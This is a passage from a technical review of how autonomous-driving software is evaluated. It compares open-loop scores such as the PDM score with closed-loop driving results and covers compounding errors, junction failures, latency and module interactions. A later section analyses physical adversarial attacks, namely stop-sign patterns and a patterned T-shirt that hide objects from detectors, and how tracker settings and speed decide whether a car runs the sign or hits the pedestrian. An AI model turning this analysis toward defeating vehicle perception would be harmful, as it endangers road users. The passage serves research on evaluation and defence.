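### Scoring what would happen if the car followed its plan

*NAVSIM* addresses the main weakness of displacement error, which is that a safe path can differ from the one the human chose. It simulates a car following the software's four-second plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

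$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if not. EP, for ego progress, is the distance covered along the route as a share of what the rule-based planner judged safely possible. TTC, for time to collision, falls to 0 if at any point the car would soon hit something by continuing at the same speed and in the same direction. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits.

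Suppose a car stays on the road, hits nothing and drives smoothly, but makes only 80% of the possible progress and once gets too close to the car in front. Its score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5 \times 0.8 + 5 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{12} = 0.50$$

A car that stands still for the whole four seconds, when it could safely have moved off, gets zero for progress and full marks for everything else, for a score of $7/12$, or 0.58. In a full mission, a car that never moved off would complete almost none of its route and score close to zero.

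The test scenes are also harder than those in nuScenes. Keeping a constant speed and direction scored 79% on the original recordings, not far below the human drivers' 91%. *NAVSIM* removed the scenes where this was good enough, along with those where the human driver scored poorly. On the remaining scenes, constant speed and direction scored 22% and the humans scored 95%.

In their own comparison of 396 scenarios in the nuPlan simulator, the PDM score agreed with closed-loop results better than displacement error did. However, the conditions favoured agreement because the closed-loop score used similar measures, other road users usually repeated their recorded movements, and the planners received the true positions of everything around them instead of camera images. Aich and colleagues found a weaker correlation in CARLA, which has more complex physics and traffic that reacts.

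Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using only published results. They looked for systems with both a NAVSIM result and a driving score on Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Eight of 15 systems had the figures needed for the comparison.

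| System | PDM score | Progress (EP) | No at-fault collision (NC) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

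The rank correlation between PDM score and driving score is 0.90, and the two scores put 25 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order. Progress alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, staying on the road 0.71, and avoiding collisions 0.45. Seven of the eight systems score between 97.8 and 98.6 on avoiding collisions, so there is little to tell them apart, and the low correlation doesn't mean that collisions are unimportant. The driving score also combines collisions with everything else it covers, so this correlation doesn't measure whether open-loop collisions predict closed-loop ones.

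SafeDrive is the clearest exception. It has the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe distance, and ranks third on PDM score but only fifth on driving score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which lowers the score little in a four-second test but leads to penalties for slowness on a whole route.

Their own tests give two reasons to doubt this explanation. SafeDrive made more progress in the open-loop test than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, but both moved ahead of it in the closed-loop ranking. The Bench2Drive protocol they used also has a looser time limit and counts slow driving towards a separate efficiency score instead of the driving score. SafeDrive may still be too timid in traffic that reacts to it, but someone would have to examine its runs to find out.

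Eight systems is also a very small sample. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 correlation for progress runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The interval for collisions runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so progress may not be the better predictor. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67. Most of the driving scores come from single evaluations, and repeating one with a different random seed can change the score by about 5 points. The systems also differ in their sensors, training data and size. They date from 2023 (UniAD) to 2026, and newer systems tend to be better at everything, which would produce a correlation between almost any two reasonable scores.

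Wang, Jiang and colleagues also propose a simpler score, $\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{EP}$, which gives the same correlation of 0.90. They calculated it from each system's averages over the whole dataset. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against rebuilding the PDM score this way, because the official score applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. For UniAD, the averages give 79.3 instead of the published 83.4. The simpler score may still be useful for ranking, but values calculated from averages can't be compared with those calculated scene by scene.

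For displacement error, the same paper compares seven systems and gives a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. The figures it prints lead to a different result. The squared differences in rank add up to 64, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.14$$

This is even closer to zero, which strengthens the paper's conclusion that displacement error does not predict driving. UniAD had the lowest error (0.73 metres) and the second-lowest driving score, while Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score with an error of 0.92 metres. The slight correlation that remains depends on one system, TCP, which had the highest error and the lowest driving score. Without TCP the correlation becomes +0.37, so systems further from the human's path tended to drive better, though with six systems that could easily be chance.

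### Which scores predict which outcomes

Some of these studies compared several networks to find the best driver, while Ul Haq and colleagues asked on which drives a given network would go wrong. A score can be useful for choosing a network even if it doesn't predict whether that network will fail on a particular road.

| Open-loop score | Closed-loop outcome | Source | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
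| Squared steering error, forward camera | Trips completed | Codevilla and colleagues | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error, with side cameras | Trips completed | Codevilla and colleagues | 0.77 |
| Mean steering error in one scenario | Greatest distance from lane centre | Ul Haq and colleagues | Below 0.5 |
| Share of frames in the wrong steering class | Driving score | Aich and colleagues | 0.22 |
| Displacement error | Driving score | Wang, Jiang and colleagues, recalculated | 0.14 |
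| PDM score | Driving score | Wang, Jiang and colleagues | 0.90 |

The PDM score has the best support for choosing between planners. A developer with many candidates can reasonably use it to drop those that are far behind, but should not rely on gaps of a few points. SafeDrive scored 3 points higher than Hydra-NeXt on PDM score but 7 points lower on driving score. Displacement error can at most identify a planner that is badly wrong, and it may not do even that on recordings of mostly straight driving. For steering networks, the choice of test images mattered at least as much as the formula, and images taken from off-course positions helped most.

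None of this evidence justifies skipping the simulated drive for a scenario just because a network did well on its images. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting a score based on recordings, which supply real sensor data, together with one from a simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car.

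Open-loop scores may predict driving better when a developer is only making one design larger. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo, the robotaxi company, which found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as it increased the data and computing power behind one family of models. The pattern did not hold between different designs. Nor is belonging to one family enough, since the best existing measure reached only about 0.61 for the 82 variants of TransFuser.

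## Which failures appear only when the car drives itself?

Open-loop tests, including the one that produces the PDM score, start each plan from a position and speed that a human driver chose. When the car drives itself, small errors can add up until it reaches positions that no recording covers. Other failures appear only when the whole system is running, such as a module that can't keep up with its inputs or a car that stops and never sets off again.

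### How small errors build up

Ul Haq and colleagues based their open-loop limit on a car that travels straight but 2.5 degrees off course, and so drifts about 1 metre sideways in 22.5 metres (2.7 seconds at 30 kilometres an hour). A constant error in the angle of the front wheels does more harm. The usual simplified model for working out how much treats the car as a bicycle. If the front wheels are off by an angle $\delta$ and the axles are a distance $L$ apart, the car follows a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$. After a distance $d$, it is off to the side by about

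$$\frac{d^2 \tan\delta}{2L}$$

In a car with axles 2.7 metres apart, a constant steering error of 1 degree moves the car about 1.6 metres sideways over 22.5 metres, or 2.7 seconds of driving. That is enough to put it over the line in an ordinary lane. After another 2.7 seconds it would be about 6.5 metres off. So it is not surprising that one of the cars in the tests left its lane even though its network's open-loop error never reached 1 degree.

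These calculations assume that the software never responds to the car's new position, but steering networks usually do. Suppose a network steers 1 degree too far left on images from the lane centre, but steers back by 5 degrees for every metre the car is from the centre. If the car settles, it settles where the two cancel, 0.2 metres left of centre. If the network steers back by only half a degree per metre, that point is 2 metres left. Both networks get the same score on images from the lane centre, because those images show the error but not the correction. This may be why adding side-camera frames improved Codevilla and colleagues' predictions so much.

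There is also a theoretical limit on how bad the build-up can get. Many end-to-end networks learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying the recorded actions of an expert driver. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of the network's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps in the drive. Suppose a drive has $H$ steps, the network makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step when tested on the expert's own positions, and no step can cost more than 1. A first mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and all the later ones, so the expected extra cost is at most

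$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon H^2$$

In a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, a network that is right 99.9% of the time would spoil 0.6 of the 600 steps on average if each mistake spoiled only its own step. The bound allows up to about 180 spoiled steps. For a two-minute drive, it allows up to about 720 of 1,200, four times as many, although the single-frame score is still 99.9%.

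The bound is so high because it does not assume that the car can recover from mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the inability to get back on track after a mistake. If the car always recovered within $k$ steps, the extra loss would be at most about $\varepsilon H k$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that without such an assumption, the bound for behaviour cloning cannot be improved in general. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that even an algorithm that can ask the expert for help during training does no better in the worst case.

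The bound also counts each action as correct or incorrect, which suits a choice between left and right better than a steering angle. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives a version for drives with no fixed end, which also limits the penalty at each step and measures errors on the expert's positions. This version measures the difference between the network's and the expert's choices with a distance that reaches its maximum even when two fixed steering angles are only a hundredth of a degree apart, so the bound isn't useful for a steering network. In theory, steering could be even worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, however long the expert's demonstrations are. These are worst cases, and a tester has to drive the car to find out how close a given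 road comes to them.

### Positions that no human driver recorded

Errors build up faster if the network becomes less accurate as the car leaves its usual path. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so almost all training images come from there. After a steering error, the car's camera records a view that is rare in the training data, so the network's next steering prediction is less reliable. If that prediction is also wrong in the same direction, the following view is rarer still.

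Simulated images could cause a similar decline by looking unlike real ones. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, checked for this in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in three dimensions and can draw the camera view from positions the recording car never took. In open loop, three end-to-end systems (UniAD, VAD and LTF) had nearly the same prediction error on the reconstructed images as on the originals. When UniAD drove the car, its error grew much faster than in open loop as it predicted further ahead. On average, UniAD completed 39% of its route, VAD 50% and LTF 65%. The image check covered only views along the recorded path, so poorer images further from that path could still explain part of the decline.

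Training data also lack dangerous moments, because a good driver avoids them. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) studied SimLingo, a camera-based system that learned from an automated expert in CARLA. On the Bench2Drive routes, SimLingo came much closer to collisions, measured by the time left before impact, than the expert had in the training data. Collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes. Bench2Drive is built around difficult situations, so some of the difference may come from the routes. Comparing SimLingo with the expert on the same routes would have shown whether it does.

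Zhong and colleagues then let SimLingo drive, had an expert take over around its failures, and trained it on the resulting data. Its driving score rose by 5.3 points on Bench2Drive and from 22 to 44 on the much longer routes of Longest6 v2. Errors that build up over a drive would explain the larger gain on longer routes, though SimLingo also had more room to improve there.

### Why cars fail at junctions

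*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested one manoeuvre, an ordinary left or right turn of about 90 degrees. It used 269 turns that human drivers had made: 99 in HUGSIM, 57 in AlpaSim and 113 in Odyssey, all simulators that reconstruct recorded streets. A car failed a turn if it left the road, caused a collision, went the wrong way, stalled or never reached the junction. Crossing lane markings or running a red light did not count as a failure.

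They also scored open-loop plans from 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far in the same direction, stayed on the road, avoided at-fault collisions and obeyed traffic lights. Four systems succeeded on 86% to 95% of these samples. The same four passed 9% to 68% of the turns in closed loop, even though the rule there was more lenient.

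| System | PDM score | AlpaSim turns passed (%) | Odyssey turns passed (%) | HUGSIM turns passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

The PDM score did not predict which of the four systems would turn best. DrivoR has the highest score and garage the lowest, but garage passed four times as many turns as DrivoR in AlpaSim. Familiarity with the simulator explains some of this difference, since garage's developers had trained it further in AlpaSim. The five systems whose developers had trained them or reported results on one of the simulators passed an average of 64% of the turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two.

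Feedback explains only part of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. In about half of the NAVSIM samples, the car is already turning when the plan begins, and the systems nearly always continue the turn. A four-second plan also need not cover the whole junction. A fairer comparison uses one system on the same kind of turn. When Gao and colleagues placed the car at the human driver's positions inside AlpaSim junctions, garage's plan for two seconds ahead was more than 1 metre from the human path on 2% to 3% of frames. The share rose to 12% when garage drove on from positions it had reached itself.

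To find where the drives went wrong, Gao and colleagues had each system drive every HUGSIM turn from eight starts. The first was 25 metres before the junction. Six more kept that distance but shifted the car half a metre left or right, rotated it 3 degrees either way, or made it 1 metre per second faster or slower. The eighth was 40 metres before the junction. The car passed from some starts and failed from others on 69% of the turns with AutoVLA, and on 23% to 41% with the other systems.

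The changes at the start mostly disappeared before the junction. Ten metres before it, the systems had removed the differences in heading and speed. Four starts in five had a heading within 2 degrees of the starts that went on to pass, but two in five of these still failed. In pairs of one failing and one passing start of the same turn, the failing car had the larger heading error in roughly half of the pairs at every distance before the junction, and in 82% of them five metres past the entry.

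They then changed the car's heading or position as it entered junctions it normally passed. The table shows how many runs failed after each change. "Their own system" is a version of the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot that they had trained to turn.

| Change at the junction entry | garage | Their own system | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved sideways by 5 cm | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
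| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A 4-degree rotation therefore made each system fail between a fifth and a third of the turns, but only in one direction. The 5-centimetre shift shows that interfering with the car was harmless in itself. It does not show that position is unimportant, because the shift was tiny compared with the rotation. A car driving straight with a 4-degree heading error would be 5 centimetres off course in less than a metre.

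The reverse test started from failed turns. Before each plan reached the controller, Gao and colleagues rotated it to cancel the difference between the car's heading and the human driver's at that point. The median correction was 0.7 degrees in AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees in Odyssey. With these corrections, 36 of 71 failed turns across the two simulators succeeded. When they rotated the plans by the same amounts in random directions, only 3 of 71 succeeded, so the disturbance alone does not explain the improvement. Correcting the car's sideways position as well did not increase the number of successful turns. A real car could not use this method because it needs the human driver's path, but the results show that many failing plans were wrong by only a degree or two.

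The build-up of small errors explains only some of these failures. If every small error grew until the car left the road, long straight stretches would be as dangerous as junctions. In Odyssey, four systems (garage, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and the researchers' own) completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches about as long as a turn, but passed only 33% to 56% of the turns. They usually corrected a drift on straight roads before it mattered, but inside junctions they often corrected a heading error too little, and it grew. Build-up fits the results for UniAD and AutoVLA better, since they completed only 54% and 67% of the straight stretches.

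The cause of the weak correction is still unknown. Gao and colleagues tested several other explanations, including late turn instructions, inaccurate route data and slow replanning, but none of these tests rescued many more turns than its control. Entry speed remains a possible cause, because limiting the car to the human driver's speed in Odyssey rescued 5 of 17 turns that their own system had failed, compared with 1 of 20 in the control.

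DrivoR receives an instruction such as "left", but mostly ignores it unless the car is moving slowly. Recordings of careful human drivers would not show this fault, because those drivers brake before turning. In NAVSIM samples taken just before a turn, the driver has often already slowed down. When DrivoR drove in HUGSIM, it reached the junctions it missed at a median speed of 8.6 metres per second (31 kilometres an hour) and often went straight on. Gao and colleagues reran 110 missed turns and gave DrivoR a speed input of only 2 metres per second. It then turned in 63 of the reruns and passed 33.

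Training a system on positions it reaches by itself can help. The usual method, called DAgger, lets the network drive, records what an expert would have done at each position, and adds those examples to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the method and tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Gao and colleagues used it on openpilot, which passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns as released. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and a second stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. Leaving out the examples from the system's own drives lowered scores by 9 to 15 points on the three simulators.

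Deliberately pushing the car off course was not a good substitute for letting it go off course by itself. After extra training on such pushes, the system recovered from 23 of 27 new ones, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But it passed no more turns when it drove normally, and its pass rate in HUGSIM was 17 points lower. Test images taken from artificially shifted positions are better than none, but they may also miss the positions that a particular system actually gets into.

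### Outputs that arrive too late

Driving software must process each set of sensor readings before the next arrives. At ten sets a second, it has 100 milliseconds. If the detector takes longer, Apollo skips any readings that have piled up and processes the newest. An ordinary accuracy test on a stored frame scores the detector's output the same way however long it took.

Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, measured these delays in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. On recorded nuScenes data, Apollo's lidar detector took 116 milliseconds on average. The lidar produced 20 scans a second, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them in a ten-scene sample. The detector generally took longer when it found more objects.

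Pham and colleagues then tested the delay in a closed-loop simulation, where Autoware had to drive 60 metres and change lanes with eight other vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. It arrived in 30 seconds. When they added four more vehicles, the share of frames that took over 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. The detector was as accurate as before, but the car stopped and never moved off, even when the lane change was safe.

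They traced the stop through several modules. The tracker treats a vehicle as gone when it has not detected it for over a second, and after enough dropped frames this happened to some vehicles. When they reappeared, the tracker treated them as new, so the prediction module had no past positions to work from and predicted their paths badly. When the vehicles were not where the module had predicted, the planner had to start again. Replanning takes a lot of computing, and once it became frequent the car froze.

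Their component-level test showed little sign of this. They had worked out which frames the software would lose to the delays and removed those frames from the input of a prediction network. With the detector that Autoware uses, removing them had no statistically significant effect on the predicted paths, partly because the software never lost more than two frames in a row.

The closed-loop result comes from one demonstration, though Pham and colleagues write that other scenarios had similar outcomes. The four extra vehicles also made the lane change itself harder, so a run with the same traffic on a faster computer would have shown how much of the problem was delay. A simulator can reproduce this kind of failure only if its clock keeps running while the software computes.

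### Modules that work against each other

Two modules can each work as designed and still fail together. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026) reports an example in AlpaSim, where the controller follows the planned positions as closely as it can. If the plan calls for harder braking than the brakes can deliver, the car overshoots those positions. Little in the controller discourages sharp steering, so it steers to reduce the error, and the car spins. This happened in 32 of 433 scenes when the researchers sent the plan straight to the controller. They fixed it by adding rules between the plan and the controller that choose a speed the car can follow. Open-loop scoring would not have revealed the spin, because no controller would have acted on the plan.

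A plan can also be close to the human driver's path but hard for the car to follow. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*. In plans from VaVAM, a system built on a video-generating network, 44% of the points required the car to turn, accelerate or brake more sharply than HUGSIM's limits allow, compared with 16% for UniAD. Most of these points were in the middle of the plan.

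Zhang and colleagues smoothed the middle points of each plan without moving its end. This changed the average distance from the human path by only about 3 centimetres, bringing VaVAM's plans slightly closer and taking UniAD's slightly further away. But on 34 HUGSIM scenes, smoothing raised VaVAM's closed-loop score from 23.1 to 39.6 and UniAD's from 27.8 to 37.3. VaVAM's plans were also closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres) than in completed ones (2.0 metres). Part of that difference may arise because a drive that ends early has less time to stray from the human path.

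Measuring displacement error could not have revealed this problem. A different single-frame test, one that checks plans against motion limits, could have found part of it without driving the car. But whether an awkward plan causes a crash depends on the controller. When the LaWanle researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their system passed only 6 of 12 turns it had passed before.

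### How other road users react

In real traffic, drivers react to each other. If a car hesitates while merging, the driver behind may close the gap, and the car then has to wait for another gap. This cannot happen in log replay because the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. They may also cause collisions that a real driver would avoid. Gao and colleagues note that recorded vehicles in AlpaSim often hit cautious systems from behind.

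HUGSIM shows how much a driver's reactions matter. It adds vehicles to 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of them steers towards the car to hit it. The human driver's recorded path scored 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without added vehicles and only 0.15 in those with them, because the recorded path cannot change to avoid them.

These two studies don't show how large an effect other drivers' reactions to the car have on their own. Measuring that would require running the same system through the same scenes twice, once with traffic that responds to the car and once with traffic that does not, and neither study did this.

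### Drives that never finish

Some failures are visible only over the whole trip. A car that stops for no reason has not hit anything or left its lane, and any single moment of the stop may look acceptable. In LaWanle, the driving system Alpamayo 1.5, which writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan, stalled in 30% of its scored HUGSIM runs, and garage stalled in 17%.

Gao, Liu and colleagues found that openpilot's planned speed gradually drops towards zero when it drives in closed loop. In an open-loop test, each new frame restores the human driver's speed, so the slowdown cannot build up. In HUGSIM, openpilot completed only 22% of its routes on average, the lowest of the seven systems they compared. It also had the best scores for avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. Testers should therefore read safety scores alongside the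 distance covered.

An early failure can also prevent the car from reaching later parts of the route. In Odyssey, the six systems released by other groups each failed to reach between 16% and 40% of their turns in time to be scored. For 114 of these 161 turns, the simulator had already ended the drive because the car had left its route, usually at an earlier junction and typically 175 metres before the turn. For another 15, the drive ran out of time, in 12 cases while the system called garage was standing still. For the remaining 32, the car arrived after the scoring period had closed.

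These missing turns affect the rankings. The LaWanle researchers' own system reached nearly every junction and came first in Odyssey, passing 56% of all the turns. On the 46 turns that every system reached, it passed 47% and came fifth, although the differences between systems were too small to be statistically clear. It led mostly because it stayed on the route long enough to attempt the turns.

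Deadlock, in which road users wait for each other to move, is harder to document, and none of these studies measured it. Autoware's endless stop looked like deadlock, but Pham and colleagues traced it to overloaded software. The recorded vehicles in AlpaSim and in the version of Odyssey used for LaWanle cannot wait for the car, so they could not have deadlocked with it. Finding deadlocks requires traffic that responds to the car and a time limit long enough to tell a long wait from a permanent one.

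## Does fooling the detector make the car misbehave?

Single-frame tests also raise false alarms, because a car can still stop at the line when its detector misses the stop sign in most frames. This matters most for research on attacks, where only about a quarter of the work in the 2022 review tested the vehicle as well as the component. Shen and colleagues recount that researchers in a 2017 paper saw no need to worry about altered objects fooling the detectors in autonomous vehicles, and that researchers in two 2018 papers then fooled camera detectors with physical objects. When Shen and colleagues wrote their review, no one studying stop-sign attacks had measured whether a car would run the sign.

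### Altered signs that the car still obeyed

Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors. Each attack was a printed pattern on a stop sign, meant to hide the sign from a detector. They measured on video how often each detector missed the altered sign, then simulated a car that missed it at the same rate. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

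On video, the detectors missed the altered signs in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, averaging about 45%. In the simulated drives, the car never crossed the stop line.

An attack success rate that counts every miss includes signs the detector would have missed anyway, and these account for most of the 71.2%. That figure is an average over nine distance bands reaching out to 45 metres, and the detector, YOLO v2, never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66%, so the pattern added only about 5 percentage points. For YOLO v5, the pattern raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%.

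The zero result is also limited to speeds at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. The main results list all three speeds, but a later comparison in the same paper leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLO v3 at 35 for this reason. At 35 miles per hour the car needs about 20 metres to stop, so with YOLO v2 it would overrun any sign, altered or not. The attack with the highest success rate could therefore be tested fairly only at 25 miles per hour.

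Ten runs are also few. If a car violates the rule in a share $r$ of all approaches, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For ten runs,

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

A car that fails to stop at the sign in a quarter of approaches could therefore still stop correctly ten times in a row. With YOLO v5, the car had no failures in 30 runs across the three speeds, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 10%, but only if the risk is the same at every speed. It probably isn't, since a faster car has to detect the sign from further away.

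### Why the car had already registered the sign

Wang and colleagues inspected the runs and found that the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point. For example, in an attack on YOLO v3 at 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. The detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away.

At an assumed 20 frames a second, the car crosses this 5-metre band in about seven frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven is $0.096^7$, or about 1 in 13 million. But a tracker that registers an object only after four detections in a row needs more than one hit. The first run of four can start at the first frame, or right after a miss at the second, third or fourth. With $p = 0.904$, the chance of getting one is

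$$p^4\,(1 + 3(1-p)) \approx 0.86$$

Between 20 and 25 metres, the detector found the sign in 38.2% of frames. Including those frames raises the chance of registering the sign in time to about 90%. On these assumptions, the car would start braking too late in roughly one approach in ten, and ten runs without a failure would still happen about a third of the time. The tracker made up for most of the detector's misses, but the absence of failures in ten runs doesn't show that the car would never brake too late.

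The assumption that misses are independent should be tested, because Wang and colleagues deleted detections at random, while real misses may cluster. In the extreme case, the detector would miss the sign in every frame of the band on 9.6% of approaches and find it in every frame on the rest, which would still give a single-frame detection rate of 90.4%. The table compares the chance that the car fails to register the sign from these seven frames alone.

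| What the car needs | Misses independent | Misses fully clustered |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10 |
| Four detections in a row | 1 in 7 | 1 in 10 |

Clustering makes a very large difference for a car that needs only one good detection, like the production cars that remember a sign until they have passed it. With the four-in-a-row rule, clustering helps the car slightly here, because the hits cluster as well as the misses. It helps more when the attack is stronger. If the detector finds the sign in only 40% of frames, the car gets four hits in a row in about 7% of approaches when the hits are scattered, and in 40% when they are fully clustered.

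Once the tracker has registered a sign, clustered misses help the attacker, because the tracker drops the sign only after an unbroken series of misses. Random deletion could therefore make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on the tracker and on when the misses occur. Sampling the original video at driving speed and keeping the frames in order would have shown which was the case for these signs.

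### Attacks designed around the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and for how a sign's size in the image changes as the car approaches. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, in their taxonomy of attacks, also attribute the original attacks' failure largely to ignoring the vehicle's physical properties. The table gives the share of frames missed before and after the redesign, over all distances and over the critical ones, where a miss can still affect whether the car stops in time. None of the three original attacks in the table had caused any violations.

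| Detector | Missed, all distances (%) | Missed, critical distances (%) | Violations after redesign at 25 / 30 / 35 mph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2 → 87.8 | 33.1 → 84.6 | 100 / – / – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3 → 70.4 | 33.8 → 65.6 | 40 / 100 / – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0 → 62.3 | 26.6 → 57.4 | 10 / 80 / 100 |

On average, the overall miss rate rose by 18 percentage points, the miss rate at critical distances by 38, and the violation rate by about 70. (The 10% for YOLO v5 comes from a further variant of the pattern and was zero without it.) The overall miss rate is a poor guide even to which attack causes more violations. The original attack on YOLO v2 hid the sign in 71.2% of frames and caused no violations, while the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid it in 62.3% and caused a violation in all ten runs at 35 miles per hour.

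The original attacks caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. But when Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, violations occurred at 35 miles per hour under the original attack on YOLO v5 in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With this weaker braking, the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance YOLO v5 detects even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames. Some of these violations might therefore have happened without any attack, but the comparison includes no runs with an unaltered sign.

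A published attack on pedestrian detection, a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector, did change the car's behaviour without any redesign. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original shirt and 82% after the redesign. With YOLO v5 and the original shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in none of the runs at 25 miles per hour, one in ten at 30 and six in ten at 35. The study gives no collision rate for pedestrians in ordinary clothes, so the shirt's contribution is uncertain here too. Still, these results contradict any general rule that attacks on detectors fail once a tracker and planner are running.

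### What speed and memory change

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap a year earlier with PASS, their platform for testing attacks. They tested three stop-sign attacks, two of which also appear in the later study, and report 45 combinations of speed, weather and light. Speeds ranged from 10 to 30 miles per hour, but their detailed results vary the weather and light only at 25. Two of the three attacks never caused a violation. The third, ShapeShifter, made the car drive through the stop sign in all ten runs at 10 miles per hour and in none at higher speeds.

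ShapeShifter's single-frame success rate was higher at the speed where the attack failed. Within 10 metres of the sign, it hid the sign in 99.8% of frames at 15 miles per hour, compared with 91.3% at 10 miles per hour, where the attack worked.

The tracker's settings explain much of this. It deleted a sign only after 40 misses in a row, which takes two seconds at 20 frames a second. At 10 miles per hour the car covers about 9 metres in that time, and it starts braking about 3 metres from the line. To make the tracker delete a registered sign before the car brakes, an attack must hide the sign in every frame from about 12 metres out. That distance rises to 20 metres at 15 miles per hour and 53 metres at 30. ShapeShifter worked best at close range, and by then a faster car was already braking for a sign it had registered earlier.

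Shen and colleagues also tested a version of the software that combined the camera's detections with a map containing the sign. At 10 miles per hour, this car stopped in every run, even though its detector missed the sign in every frame within 10 metres. A map can compensate for any number of missed detections if it is up to date.

Jia and colleagues estimate that even an attack that succeeds in 98% of frames may not be enough to defeat tracking. If misses are independent, the chance of 40 in a row, which would make one tracker delete the sign after two seconds, is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six misses, so the same attack has a $0.98^6$, or about 89%, chance of removing the sign within a third of a second. A frame-level success rate therefore doesn't show how an attack would affect the car unless the tester also states the tracker's settings.

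However, a tracker that keeps a real sign through two seconds of missed detections will also keep a false one for two seconds after the detector stops reporting it.

### Closed-loop attacks in 2026

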